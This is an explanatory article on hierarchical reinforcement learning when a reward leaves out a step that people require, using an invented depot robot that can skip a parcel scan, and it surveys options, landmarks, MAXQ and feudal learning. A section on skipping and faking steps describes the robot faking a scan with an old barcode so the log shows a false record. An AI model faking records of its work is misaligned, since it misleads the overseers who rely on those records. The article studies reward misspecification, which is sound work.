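# Hierarchical reinforcement learning when the reward omits a required step

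## Required steps that a reward can leave out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to make its total reward as large as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning breaks a long task into smaller ones. The agent learns to do each smaller task, such as opening a door or picking up an object, and then learns how to combine them to complete the long task.

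The simplest reward to write covers only the end of the task, for example one point for a delivered parcel or a finished level. This is often enough. An agent that needs a key to finish the level will learn to fetch it, because it can't earn the point without the key. But people may also require a security scan of every parcel before delivery, and a robot can deliver a parcel without scanning it. Fetching the key and scanning the parcel would look alike on a list of instructions, but an agent that learns from the outcome gets the same reward whether or not it scans.

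### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state, acts, and receives a reward and a new state. The transition function gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters. For a robot, this could include whether it holds a key as well as where it stands.

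A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it as a mapping from states to the probabilities of taking each available action. The agent's objective is a policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and r₁ is the reward that follows the first action. The first reward counts in full, the second shrinks by a factor of γ, and a reward on the tenth time step shrinks by γ⁹. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, and several policies can tie for that place.

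A reward at the very end of a task can still teach the agent what to do at the beginning. Q-learning, one of the most common learning methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every time step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the size of the correction, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Each estimate moves toward the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Over many runs, the value of the final reward spreads backward from the last action to earlier ones. Fetching a key therefore gets a high estimate even though it earns no reward itself.

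### A delivery robot

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A robot starts in a depot with a parcel. The door to the delivery room is locked, the key is elsewhere in the depot, and a scanner is in a side room. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it delivers the parcel, which ends the episode (one run of the task), and 0 at every other time step. The depot's operators require a scan before delivery, but the reward does not depend on it. Fetching the key and delivering the parcel takes 10 time steps, or 16 with a visit to the scanner. The discount factor is 0.99.

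| What the robot does | Time steps to delivery | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the key on its hook | never delivers | 0 |
| Fetches the key, skips the scan | 10 | 0.99⁹ = 0.914 |
| Fetches the key, has the parcel scanned | 16 | 0.99¹⁵ = 0.860 |

The best policy under this reward fetches the key and skips the scan. Even a robot that learned perfectly would skip the scan, because scanning every parcel would earn it less reward.

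The difference is only about 6 percent. A discount factor closer to 1 shrinks it, but γ⁹ is larger than γ¹⁵ for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the shorter route always has the higher return. At γ = 1 both routes return 1, so the reward favors neither, and whether the robot visits the scanner depends on chance during training.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) write in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that agents that learn from reward "are indifferent to anything left out inadvertently". This is true at γ = 1, where the return is the same with or without the scan. But discounting gives the agent a reason to skip a step that takes time, because each time step spent on the scan lowers the return.

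In one of Shah and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a reward omits a step much like the scan. A toy train stops after 10 time steps without a fresh battery, and the person in charge wants it to keep running. The optimal policy let the train run out of power when the robot was rewarded only for standing at a purple door, but kept it supplied with batteries when the reward also covered keeping the train running. The robot had full knowledge of how its world worked, so the train stopped because of the reward, not because of poor training.

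### Options and the two-level agent

Ten time steps are few compared with the thousands of decisions a robot faces in a single delivery when it sends commands to its joints many times a second. An agent that explores by trying joint movements at random may never reach the reward. Options group these decisions. Sutton and colleagues define an option by three components: a policy, a termination condition β(s) that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states in which the option may start. Their example is an option for opening a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it; its termination condition is met when the door is open; and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door.

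The agent picks an option whose initiation set contains the current state. The option's policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The option then either stops, with probability β, or chooses the next action. When it stops, the agent picks again. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one time step, so an agent can freely mix long and short choices.

The resulting agent has two levels. A high-level policy selects options, and each option's own policy selects actions until the option ends. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this arrangement "call-and-return", by analogy with a program that calls a subroutine and waits for it to finish. The high level then makes only a few decisions, each of variable length, in what is called a semi-Markov decision process. The discount still applies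 at every underlying time step, so a reward that follows a slow option is discounted more than the same reward after a fast one, even though each option is a single choice for the high level.

Suppose the delivery robot has three options: fetching the key, which takes 4 time steps, scanning the parcel, which takes 6, and delivering it, which also takes 6. Once the robot has the key, the expected return is 0.99⁵ = 0.951 if the high level chooses delivery at once and 0.99¹¹ = 0.895 if it chooses scanning first, so it learns to deliver without scanning. Multiplying both numbers by 0.99⁴, to account for the time spent fetching the key, gives returns of 0.914 and 0.860 from the start of the task.

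The robot can skip scanning however well it has learned to scan. Each option needs its own objective to learn a policy, and designers commonly supply a pseudo-reward, which counts only inside the option. Sutton and colleagues did this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. To train an option for reaching one particular hallway, they gave a value of 1 for ending there and 0 for ending in the room's other hallway or elsewhere outside the room. The option learned its route while the task as a whole had no goal or reward. In the same way, the depot robot could learn a faultless scanning option from a pseudo-reward for scanned parcels and then never use it, because the high level learns from the reward for delivery.

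Options therefore speed up learning without changing which behavior is best, provided the agent can still choose ordinary actions. Klissarov and colleagues note that ordinary actions alone can always express an optimal policy, whereas restricting the agent to a fixed set of options may prevent it from following one. The framework also doesn't specify which subgoals (the states or events that options are meant to bring about) an agent should have. Sutton and colleagues took subgoals as given and left open where they come from. Most later work on that question, including nearly all that Klissarov and colleagues survey, has aimed to find subgoals that help an agent explore, learn faster or reuse what it has learned. A scan that people require for their own reasons may not help with any of these.

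### Forced steps and wanted steps

Some subgoals are strictly necessary. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) define a bottleneck as a state that lies on every possible path from the starting state to the goal, under any policy that has some chance of reaching the goal. If even one possible path avoids a state, that state is not a bottleneck. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends on the transitions and the goal, not on anyone's beliefs or preferences.

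The doorway of the delivery room is a natural example, and so is the key, although the robot can pick up the key in more than one state. If the state records everything relevant, a robot that picks up the key before scanning passes through different states from one that picks it up after scanning, so no single state of picking up the key lies on both paths. On both paths, however, the robot holds the key at some point. In research on automated planning, *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) calls a fact a landmark if it is true at some point in every valid plan. Holding the key is a landmark of the delivery task, and it extends the idea of a bottleneck from one state to all the states in which the robot holds the key.

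A step is forced if the environment does not allow the rewarded outcome without it, and wanted if people require it but the outcome can occur without it. The reward for delivery indirectly encourages every forced step, since skipping any of them reduces the return to 0. The scan is a wanted step, so it earns no reward, and the time it takes lowers the return.

Telling the two apart can be hard in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so the problem is widely believed to have no efficient general solution. Many learning methods use statistics instead. An early one, which Klissarov and colleagues describe, scores a state by how much more likely it is to appear on successful runs than on unsuccessful ones. In a depot where people had done a scan on every past delivery, such a score could pick out the scanner along with the key,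 even though a robot with a different policy could make the delivery without going to the scanner.

Required steps are common outside invented depot examples. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) test agents that must get a patient's permission before sharing the patient's records. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct final state but violates mandatory constraints. Instructions to language-model agents offer a loose parallel. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that unclear or missing goals hindered completion, while unclear or missing constraints barely affected completion but weakened compliance.

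### Why people leave steps unsaid

The obvious remedy is to mention the scan, but people often leave out such requirements, either through carelessness or because they do not know that an alternative exists. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice sends a household robot to a door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. In an example from Tulli and colleagues, a tourist asks an agent for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the center, which is part of what the tourist came to see, but does not ask for this because every route the tourist can imagine includes it. The tourist does not know that the city has a metro. The agent knows about the metro and about roadworks above ground, so it plans a journey through tunnels.

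Tulli and colleagues express the mismatch with two MDPs that have the same states and goal but different transition functions. One MDP represents the agent's model of how the world works, and the other represents the user's beliefs about it. An implicit subgoal is a state that the user wants the agent to visit and that is a bottleneck in the user's MDP. The user leaves it out because it looks unavoidable. The omission does no harm if the state is also a bottleneck in the agent's MDP. If it isn't, the agent can reach the goal without visiting it, and their method has the agent ask the user about such states.

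The depot fits this description if the manager who wrote the reward believed that the door would open only for a scanned parcel. The manager would then have considered the scan a forced step, as safe to leave out of the reward as the key, when in fact the key alone opens the door. The same problem can arise without any initial mistake if the door once did check for a scan and someone later replaced the lock. The scan then changes from a forced step to a wanted one, but the reward stays the same.

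Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, turn this into a definition of a bad reward. They represent each expectation as a limit on how often the agent should visit certain states. The frequency must be zero for a state to avoid and above zero for a required state such as "parcel scanned". A reward is acceptable to its author if every policy the author thinks it could produce meets all the expectations. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real environment fails to meet one of them. The manager's reward is acceptable to its author but misspecified. It would still be misspecified at γ = 1, where scanning and skipping tie, because at least one optimal policy would skip the scan.

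They also ask why people do not hand over the full list of their expectations. The list may be far longer than a reward, which can fit into a few lines of code. People also leave out prohibitions on events they wrongly consider impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table, whereas the tourist left out a demand because it seemed certain to be met.

Specifying the reward more carefully does not always help. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a supervisor who has confused two switches, one that leads to a safe state and one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward that looks right to this supervisor will send the agent to the wrong switch. The confusion does not change the supervisor's expectation that the agent should end up in a safe state.

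Tulli and colleagues' definition covers only some unstated steps. It leaves out the case where a manager knew that the robot could bypass the scanner but forgot to say so. That manager had no false belief about the depot, and no one thought the scan was a bottleneck.

### Skipping, faking and pursuing a step for its own sake

An agent can go wrong on a wanted step in several ways. It skips the step if it does not perform it, as when the robot takes the key and walks past the scanner to the delivery room. It fakes the step if it produces the outward sign without the event the sign stands for. For example, the robot might hold a barcode from yesterday's parcel under the scanner, so that the depot's log records a scan while today's parcel goes through unexamined. It pursues the step for its own sake if the step has become a goal apart from the task it was meant to serve, as when the robot scans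 the same parcel again and again while the recipient waits.

These failures have different causes. When only delivery is rewarded, the best policy is to skip the scan, and a false log entry takes time without adding reward. Faking an entry becomes worthwhile when something depends on the log, such as an inspection or a bonus for each recorded scan. A bonus can also make repeated scanning worthwhile. Trying to fix skipping can therefore cause either of the other two failures.

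This is why researchers who agree that the parcel needs a scan can still disagree about where, if anywhere, to specify it. Designers could leave the scan out of the specification and hope that a good enough measure of the outcome will lead the agent to scan anyway. They could also build it into the reward or into the subtasks that the agent learns. Alternatively, the agent could infer that people want the scan, ask them, or receive an instruction to scan when it starts work.

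## The view that rewarding the final outcome is enough

A designer who rewards a robot only for deliveries does not have to know the steps involved, and a list of those steps can be wrong. If the delivery room has a second door that nobody locks, a robot that earns a bonus for fetching the key will make a pointless trip, while one rewarded only for deliveries can use the open door. The outcome reward also stays correct when someone moves the key or changes the lock, because the robot can learn a new route from the same reward. The argument for leaving steps out of the reward has a firm mathematical basis when those steps are forced.

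### How an unrewarded key gains value

The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. For the best possible policy, Sutton and colleagues give it in this form:

V\*(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected return from state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in s. The maximum is over actions and the sum is over possible next states.

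In the depot, we calculate the values backward from delivery. One time step before delivery, the best action earns 1 and ends the episode, so that state has a value of 1. The state before it has a value of 0.99, and so on back to the state where the robot has just picked up the key, which has the value of 0.951 calculated earlier. One time step before that, the robot is at the hook with an empty gripper. Grasping the key earns no reward, but it leads to a state worth 0.951, so the action is worth 0.99 × 0.951 = 0.941. Stepping away and coming back would add two time steps and lower this to 0.923, so the best policy grasps the key.

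Options can speed up this calculation. In their grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues applied the equation to every cell repeatedly. The region of correct values grew by one cell per pass with ordinary actions, but by one room per pass with options for walking to the hallways, so two passes were enough for a complete optimal policy. The goal in that task was a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task, because they stopped only at hallways. With both ordinary actions and hallway options available, values spread cell by cell until they reached a hallway and then room by room.

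### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) extend this reasoning to intelligence in general, proposing that perception, language, social skill and other abilities can all arise because they help an agent obtain reward. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness, for instance, has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they are, so no one needs to set a separate goal for each ability. The paper's four authors include the three researchers who introduced options.

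Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had divided the game into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine the parts. AlphaZero learned them as one skill and found new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues expect agents in richer worlds to learn subgoals in the same way, because a single goal such as survival or battery life may implicitly require an agent to achieve a wide variety of them.

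Proponents of this view don't guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that learning can fail in environments constructed to defeat it. They also consider feedback along the way essential when experience is very long or never ends, so their view allows frequent rewards as long as those rewards measure progress toward the goal.

The hypothesis is easily confused with the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that rewards can represent every goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out the conditions goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to be true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) responded directly to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objecting to the use of a single number as the reward.

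Silver and colleagues expect a good learner to acquire whatever abilities it repeatedly needs in its environment, but these may not include carrying out a required step. In the depot, the agent needs the key to earn the reward but can skip the scan. They also suggest that very different rewards may produce similar abilities. This is plausible for abilities, but not for the steps a designer wants. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness and one that maximizes its owner's approval would both have to recognize a plate of leftovers, but only the second would have a reason to ask before throwing them away.

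### The cost of search

A final reward can affect the estimated values of earlier steps only after the agent has found it. Suppose a task requires one particular sequence of 20 actions, with 4 options at each step, and the agent chooses uniformly at random. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, so the right one comes up about once in 1.1 trillion tries. At a thousand tries per second, the agent would take about 35 years on average to find its first reward.

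Now suppose the agent has 6 options, each lasting 5 time steps, and one particular sequence of 4 options completes the task. There are 6⁴ possible sequences, so the right one comes up once in 1,296 tries, or every 1.3 seconds at the same speed.

Real tasks usually have more than one solution, and learning agents soon stop choosing uniformly, so the numbers only illustrate the scale of the problem. They also apply only if the agent already has the four options it needs and few others. With 60 options instead of 6, the right sequence would come up about once in 13 million tries. If the designer names no steps, the agent must therefore find useful options by itself.

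### Finding options without a list of steps

One family of methods identifies likely bottlenecks in the agent's experience and uses a pseudo-reward to train an option to reach each one. The agent finds these subgoals itself, using a procedure the designer supplies. But methods that compare successful runs with unsuccessful ones need some successes first, which the agent lacks when the reward is hard to find.

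Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained options without subgoals in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. The designer chooses only the number of options. Training then adjusts the options' policies, their stopping rules and the high-level policy together to increase the return of the whole task. An option's policy shifts toward actions with higher expected returns, and its stopping probability β rises in states where switching to another option has a higher estimated return than continuing.

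This stopping rule depends on the advantage A, the value of carrying on with the current option minus the value of choosing again. An agent that chooses well never loses by choosing again, since it can pick the same option, so A is at most 0 and training tends to push β up. Options become shorter until they last a single time step, and are then just ordinary actions. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that ordinary actions can already solve any MDP optimally, so options that learn only from the return tend to disappear. A common remedy is to add a deliberation cost η to A, so that the agent keeps its current option unless another is better by more than η.

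More training does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion time steps on NetHack, a dungeon game in which successful runs often last tens of thousands of time steps. A two-level agent that learned from the game score alone did about as well as agents with no hierarchy. It did better than them only when its options had their own rewards. In a smaller game, the player had to leave a fight with zombies to heal in a temple. Healing took dozens of time steps and earned no reward, but it made more kills possible later. Every agent except the two-level one with option rewards leveled off at about five kills. The Bellman equation assigns healing its full value in this game, so the reward was adequate and the problem was in the learning.

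In a third approach, the agent looks for causes. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning* that random behavior in a complex world rarely produces the experience an agent needs to discover subgoals. In their Minecraft example, an agent that has learned to make stone pickaxes varies how many it has and finds that the number affects its chance of getting iron ore. It then learns to get the ore and can test what the ore makes possible.

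*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) made this search more selective. In its introductory example, a craftsman gets a reward only for a finished pickaxe, which requires wood and stone. The agent knows from the start which resources to watch, but not how they depend on one another. It first learns to collect wood and stone, using a pseudo-reward for each. It then collects stone many times, acts at random afterward, and checks whether it can now obtain anything new. Stone alone is not enough, but when the agent collects wood as well, its random actions begin to produce pickaxes. It therefore records both as causes and trains a policy for making a pickaxe.

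With many resources, the order in which the agent tests them matters. One of Khorasani and colleagues' rules picks the resource x with the largest estimated causal effect on the final goal:

E[goal | do(x = 1)] − E[goal | do(x = 0)]

Here "do" means that the agent sets the value of x itself instead of observing it. If n subgoals form a tree with b branches at each point, the training needed grows no faster than b log² n, compared with at least bn² when the agent picks subgoals at random. The proof assumes that the agent detects the relevant causal links correctly, but in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the estimated graph had on average 6.0 missing links and 6.3 false ones. With a reward only for the final item, the agents still learned faster than those trained with five earlier methods, including the one by Peng and colleagues.

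In the depot, this rule would give the key a positive score and the scan a score of 0, because scanning does not make delivery more likely. As the method got better at ignoring irrelevant subgoals, it would ignore the scan more reliably.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was long a standard test of whether an agent could find required steps with little help. The player has to find keys and get through a series of rooms, and hundreds of precise actions can separate one reward from the next. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reports that standard learning methods had until then scored 2,500 points or less and failed to finish the first level, even after as many as 22 billion frames of play. Classical planning methods, which could try out moves in the game emulator, had scored 0.

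Agents did better with intrinsic motivation, an added reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This reward encourages exploration but does not identify which steps matter. The best of these methods averaged about 11,500 points. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested two reasons why they did not score higher. An agent may use up the novelty in one area, move on to another, and have no incentive to return to a promising place it left. It may also fail to get back there because the random actions it takes to explore disrupt a long, precise route.

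Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has encountered and how to reach them. It picks one, returns to it without any random actions, and only then explores. Afterward, a neural network learns to imitate the best runs so that it can repeat them when the game includes some randomness. The simplest version, which told situations apart only by an 11-by-8-pixel grayscale image of the screen, averaged 43,763 points.

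A second version also used knowledge of the game. Its archive recorded the player's position, the room, the level, and where the player had found the keys it was holding. This version averaged 666,474 points, and its best run passed 18 million, more than ten times the human world record. The first version is good evidence that an agent can find long chains of required steps that no one has listed. The difference between the two shows how much it helps to tell the agent what to track, even without rewarding it for collecting keys.

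### Colored cells in a set order

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found options inside a neural network that had learned to imitate. Their agents must visit colored cells in a set order. One version of the task uses a 7-by-7 grid with eight colored cells and four walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", walks by applying torque to its eight joints. The layout changes every episode, and stepping on a wrong color ends the episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and 0 otherwise.

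Before any reinforcement learning, a network learned to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels showing which color an expert was heading for, but the network's internal activations still held some information about that color. On the grid, a simple classifier using the middle layers correctly identified the current subgoal, out of four possible ones, about half the time.

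Kobayashi and colleagues then froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller changes the activations e halfway through the first network:

e ← e + Ue

It computes the matrix U from a short code z, and a switch β between 0 and 1 decides whether the code stays or changes:

z = β × (new code) + (1 − β) × (old code)

When β is near 0, the metacontroller keeps the current code, and when β is near 1, it replaces it with a new one. The metacontroller learned by predicting the experts' actions with access to the whole recording, under a penalty that limited how much information the codes could carry. After training, the switch fired almost exactly when an expert turned toward a new subgoal, although no one had labeled those moments. A code therefore works much like an option, because it sets the behavior until the switch ends it.

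In the last stage, called internal RL, a new policy learned to choose codes from the final reward alone. The test sequences were in a new order and longer than the recorded ones, with 12 colors instead of 6 for the grid and 4 instead of 3 for the ant. When the imitating network sampled ordinary actions, it completed a test sequence about once in a million attempts. The grid sequence consisted of six pairs of colors, drawn from four pairs whose colors the experts always visited together. An agent that chose among those four pairs at random and carried out each choice perfectly would succeed once in 4,096 attempts.

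The experiment compared internal RL with four alternatives:

| Method | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|
| Internal RL | "high success rate" |
| Reinforcement learning on the imitating network's ordinary actions | failed to learn |
| CompILE, an earlier way to learn options from unlabeled recordings | failed to learn |
| Metacontroller that picks a new code at every time step | failed to learn |
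| Metacontroller trained together with the imitating network | failed to learn |

Kobayashi and colleagues plot the success of internal RL as learning curves over 30 runs and do not state a final percentage. For the ant, the curves show success relative to the expert, which succeeded on only 70 percent of test episodes. The third alternative also had a high success rate at the start but could not improve on it. The fourth usually used a single code for the whole run, so a high-level policy had nothing to choose between.

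Individual codes were unreliable. In one check on the ant, a code for walking to a given color raised the rate of reaching it from 23 to 36 percent. In another, a code raised the share of attempts in which the ant went straight from the first color to the second from 10 to 24 percent. The ant's recordings did not include this move.

This is strong evidence that a sparse final reward can be enough once an agent has good options, though the guidance came from recordings of experts that already walked from color to color. The ant's expert had learned to do so with an arrow toward the next cell and an extra reward for moving that way.

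The colors also differ from the depot's scan because the reward depends on the entire sequence. An agent that leaves out a color gets nothing, so every color is a forced step. The depot equivalent would be to reward the robot only for parcels it had scanned and then delivered. If the ant's reward had depended only on reaching the last color, and the other colors had not ended the episode, the best policy would have been to walk straight there.

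### Why options give no reason to scan

This view is limited because adding options leaves the optimal values unchanged, as Sutton and colleagues note. A running option only selects ordinary actions, so any policy over options is also a way of selecting ordinary actions, though the selection may depend on which option is running and so on the past. In an MDP, the present state already contains everything relevant to the future, so this memory cannot raise the highest possible return. Options cannot lower it either, because the agent can ignore them.

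Two depot states that differ only in whether the robot has scanned the parcel have the same value under the Bellman equation, because the same actions lead from either one to the same places and the same reward. Having the key does change a state's value, so better options help the robot find the key but give it no reason to scan.

The argument no longer applies if the agent loses access to ordinary actions. A robot whose only delivery option includes a scan will scan every parcel, although it could get more reward without the restriction. This might happen by accident. If a robot learned its options from recordings of workers who always scanned before delivering, it might learn the two steps as one unit, as happened with the pairs of colors on the grid. Later training on ordinary actions could separate them, because skipping the scan would still bring more reward.

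### Measuring the outcome better

A defender of outcome rewards can reply that the depot measures the wrong outcome. Scans serve a purpose, perhaps catching dangerous parcels, and the reward could cover that purpose directly. Suppose 1 parcel in 100 is dangerous, a scan always detects it, and delivering it incurs a penalty of 10. A robot that never scans then has an expected return of 0.914 × 0.9 = 0.822. A robot that scans every parcel and holds back the dangerous ones has an expected return of 0.860 × 0.99 = 0.851. Scanning is now the better policy, even though the reward still has no term for it.

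This is the best defense of the view for wanted steps, and it works when the harm is common enough and someone records it. If only 1 parcel in 10,000 were dangerous, the penalty would have to exceed about 590 before scanning increased the expected reward, and the robot would seldom encounter such a parcel in training. The robot would also earn more reward if it stopped scanning any group of parcels that had proved safe, whether or not the operators agreed.

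Some steps do not serve any measurable later result. A hospital that requires a patient's permission before sharing records requires it even if the patient would never have found out or objected. A reward can cover that requirement only by checking for the permission, and whoever writes the check has to name the step.

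## The view that designers should specify the subtasks

The depot's operators know that they want a scan and that the robot needs a key, but an outcome reward doesn't use this knowledge. Designers can write these steps into the hierarchy, which gives the agent fewer behaviors to search through and can make it carry out a step that earns no reward.

Designers can restrict the agent's choices so that every permitted route includes the required step. They can also give a subtask its own reward, so that the agent learns to carry it out. In the depot, a restriction can make the robot start the scanning subtask, and a reward for that subtask can make it finish the scan.

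### Restricting the agent's choices

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, compares several ways to define a subtask. A programmer can write the subtask's whole policy in advance, as in the simplest use of options. Alternatively, the programmer can write part of the policy and leave some choices to learning, or specify only when the subtask ends and how good each ending is.

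Parr and Russell described hierarchical abstract machines in 1998. Each machine is a partial policy in the form of a finite-state controller, a small program that moves between a fixed set of internal states. At some points the machine allows several next moves, and the agent learns which to take. A machine for the depot could make the robot fetch the key, drive to the scanner, scan the parcel and deliver it, while leaving the driving routes open. The robot could then learn faster routes but not learn to skip the scan.

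Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, restricts the agent with a task graph, which lists the actions and smaller subtasks that each subtask may use. The main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that collects a passenger at one of four marked places and drops the passenger at another. The top-level subtask, Root, can call Get and Put. Get uses Navigate and the pickup action, while Put uses Navigate and the putdown action. Navigate can only move the taxi north, south, east or west, so the taxi never tries to drop the passenger in the middle of a drive. The programmer supplies the graph, and the agent learns a policy for each subtask.

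MAXQ also lets the list of available subtasks depend on the state. In the depot, a designer could make the delivery subtask available only once the robot has scanned the parcel. The best permitted policy then scans every parcel, even though the robot is still rewarded only for delivery.

Dietterich uses restrictions mainly to shorten the search, and accepts that they may rule out the optimal policy. A machine that prescribes fetching the key will keep sending the robot for it even if a second door is open, which wastes time. The operators want this rigidity for the scan, since they require one whether or not the robot could deliver without it.

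The restriction works only while the agent keeps to the hierarchy. Dietterich also describes non-hierarchical execution, in which the agent reconsiders its choices at every time step instead of waiting for a subtask to end. This can improve the learned policy considerably, but it also lets the agent abandon a subtask halfway. A designer could then no longer rely on the scanning subtask always running to its end, though a rule that makes delivery unavailable for unscanned parcels would still hold.

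### Feudal learning

A robot that has to start the scanning subtask must still learn how to scan, and a reward for delivery gives it little guidance. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with a hierarchy of "managers", each of which sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for completing them. A command need not mean anything to the lower level at first. It acquires a meaning as the lower level learns which behavior earns reward under it. In a simple maze, the system eventually explored more efficiently than ordinary Q-learning.

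The central principle of *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* is "reward hiding", which means that managers must reward the level below for doing as they ask "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". If a manager orders a scan and the worker carries it out, the worker receives its reward even if the robot then drops the parcel on the way to the delivery room. If the reward depended on delivery, the worker would sometimes earn nothing for a perfect scan, and it could earn a reward without scanning.

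The principle helps a worker learn a step, but the highest manager is still rewarded for the goal of the whole task. If that goal is delivery, no manager is rewarded for ordering a scan, so a designer would have to require managers to order one.

Dietterich objects on more technical grounds that the feudal algorithm suits only a specific kind of problem and does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy. MAXQ keeps separate rewards for subtasks but makes clear what kind of policy the agent will end up with.

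### How MAXQ divides the value of a task

A MAXQ subtask consists of a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. In practice, Dietterich gave successful endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100.

The method splits the value of each choice into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

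Q(i, s, a) is the expected return within subtask i if the agent chooses a in state s. It is the sum of V(a, s), the expected reward while a is running, and the completion function C(i, s, a), the expected reward from then until i ends. If a is a subtask, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to ordinary actions.

In the taxi example, every action costs 1 and delivering the passenger earns 20. Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, whose destination is seven moves from there. The taxi needs one move, a pickup, seven more moves and a putdown, so the value of the state is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ arrives at the same number by adding four parts:

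- −1 for moving north
- 0 for completing Navigate, which ends with that move
- −1 for completing Get, which still requires the pickup
- 12 for completing Root, which requires eight more actions and earns 20.

This division lets the taxi learn Navigate once and use it to reach both the passenger and the destination. Navigate can also ignore whether the passenger is on board, because that has no effect on the route. Dietterich found that MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when its subtasks ignored such irrelevant details. Without that simplification, it did no better than the learning algorithm for hierarchical abstract machines, and sometimes worse.

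### Two kinds of optimality

When each subtask has its own reward, combining the best policy for each subtask may not produce the best policy for the whole task. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return of any policy the hierarchy permits. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy.

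Dietterich illustrates the difference with a maze of two rooms joined by two doors. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room, and each move gives a reward of -1. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 for either door. A second subtask then takes the robot to the goal, which is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts 3 moves from the upper door and 1 from the lower one.

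| Exit used | Cost of leaving the room | Cost from exit to goal | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Exit is optimized only for the number of moves needed to leave the room, so the recursively optimal policy uses the lower door. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the upper door. The lower door is better only when it is more than four moves closer.

The programmer can remove the difference by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper exit and −6 for the lower one. But the programmer would then have to know the value of each exit before the robot has learned it. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly, which may take as long as learning without a hierarchy.

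A badly defined subtask can also stop the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer counts leaving the right room as a success for the second subtask, just as leaving the left room is a success for Exit. From most squares in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves, Exit sends it back, and the two subtasks alternate forever. The programmer can fix this by counting only reaching the goal as a success, but Dietterich warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

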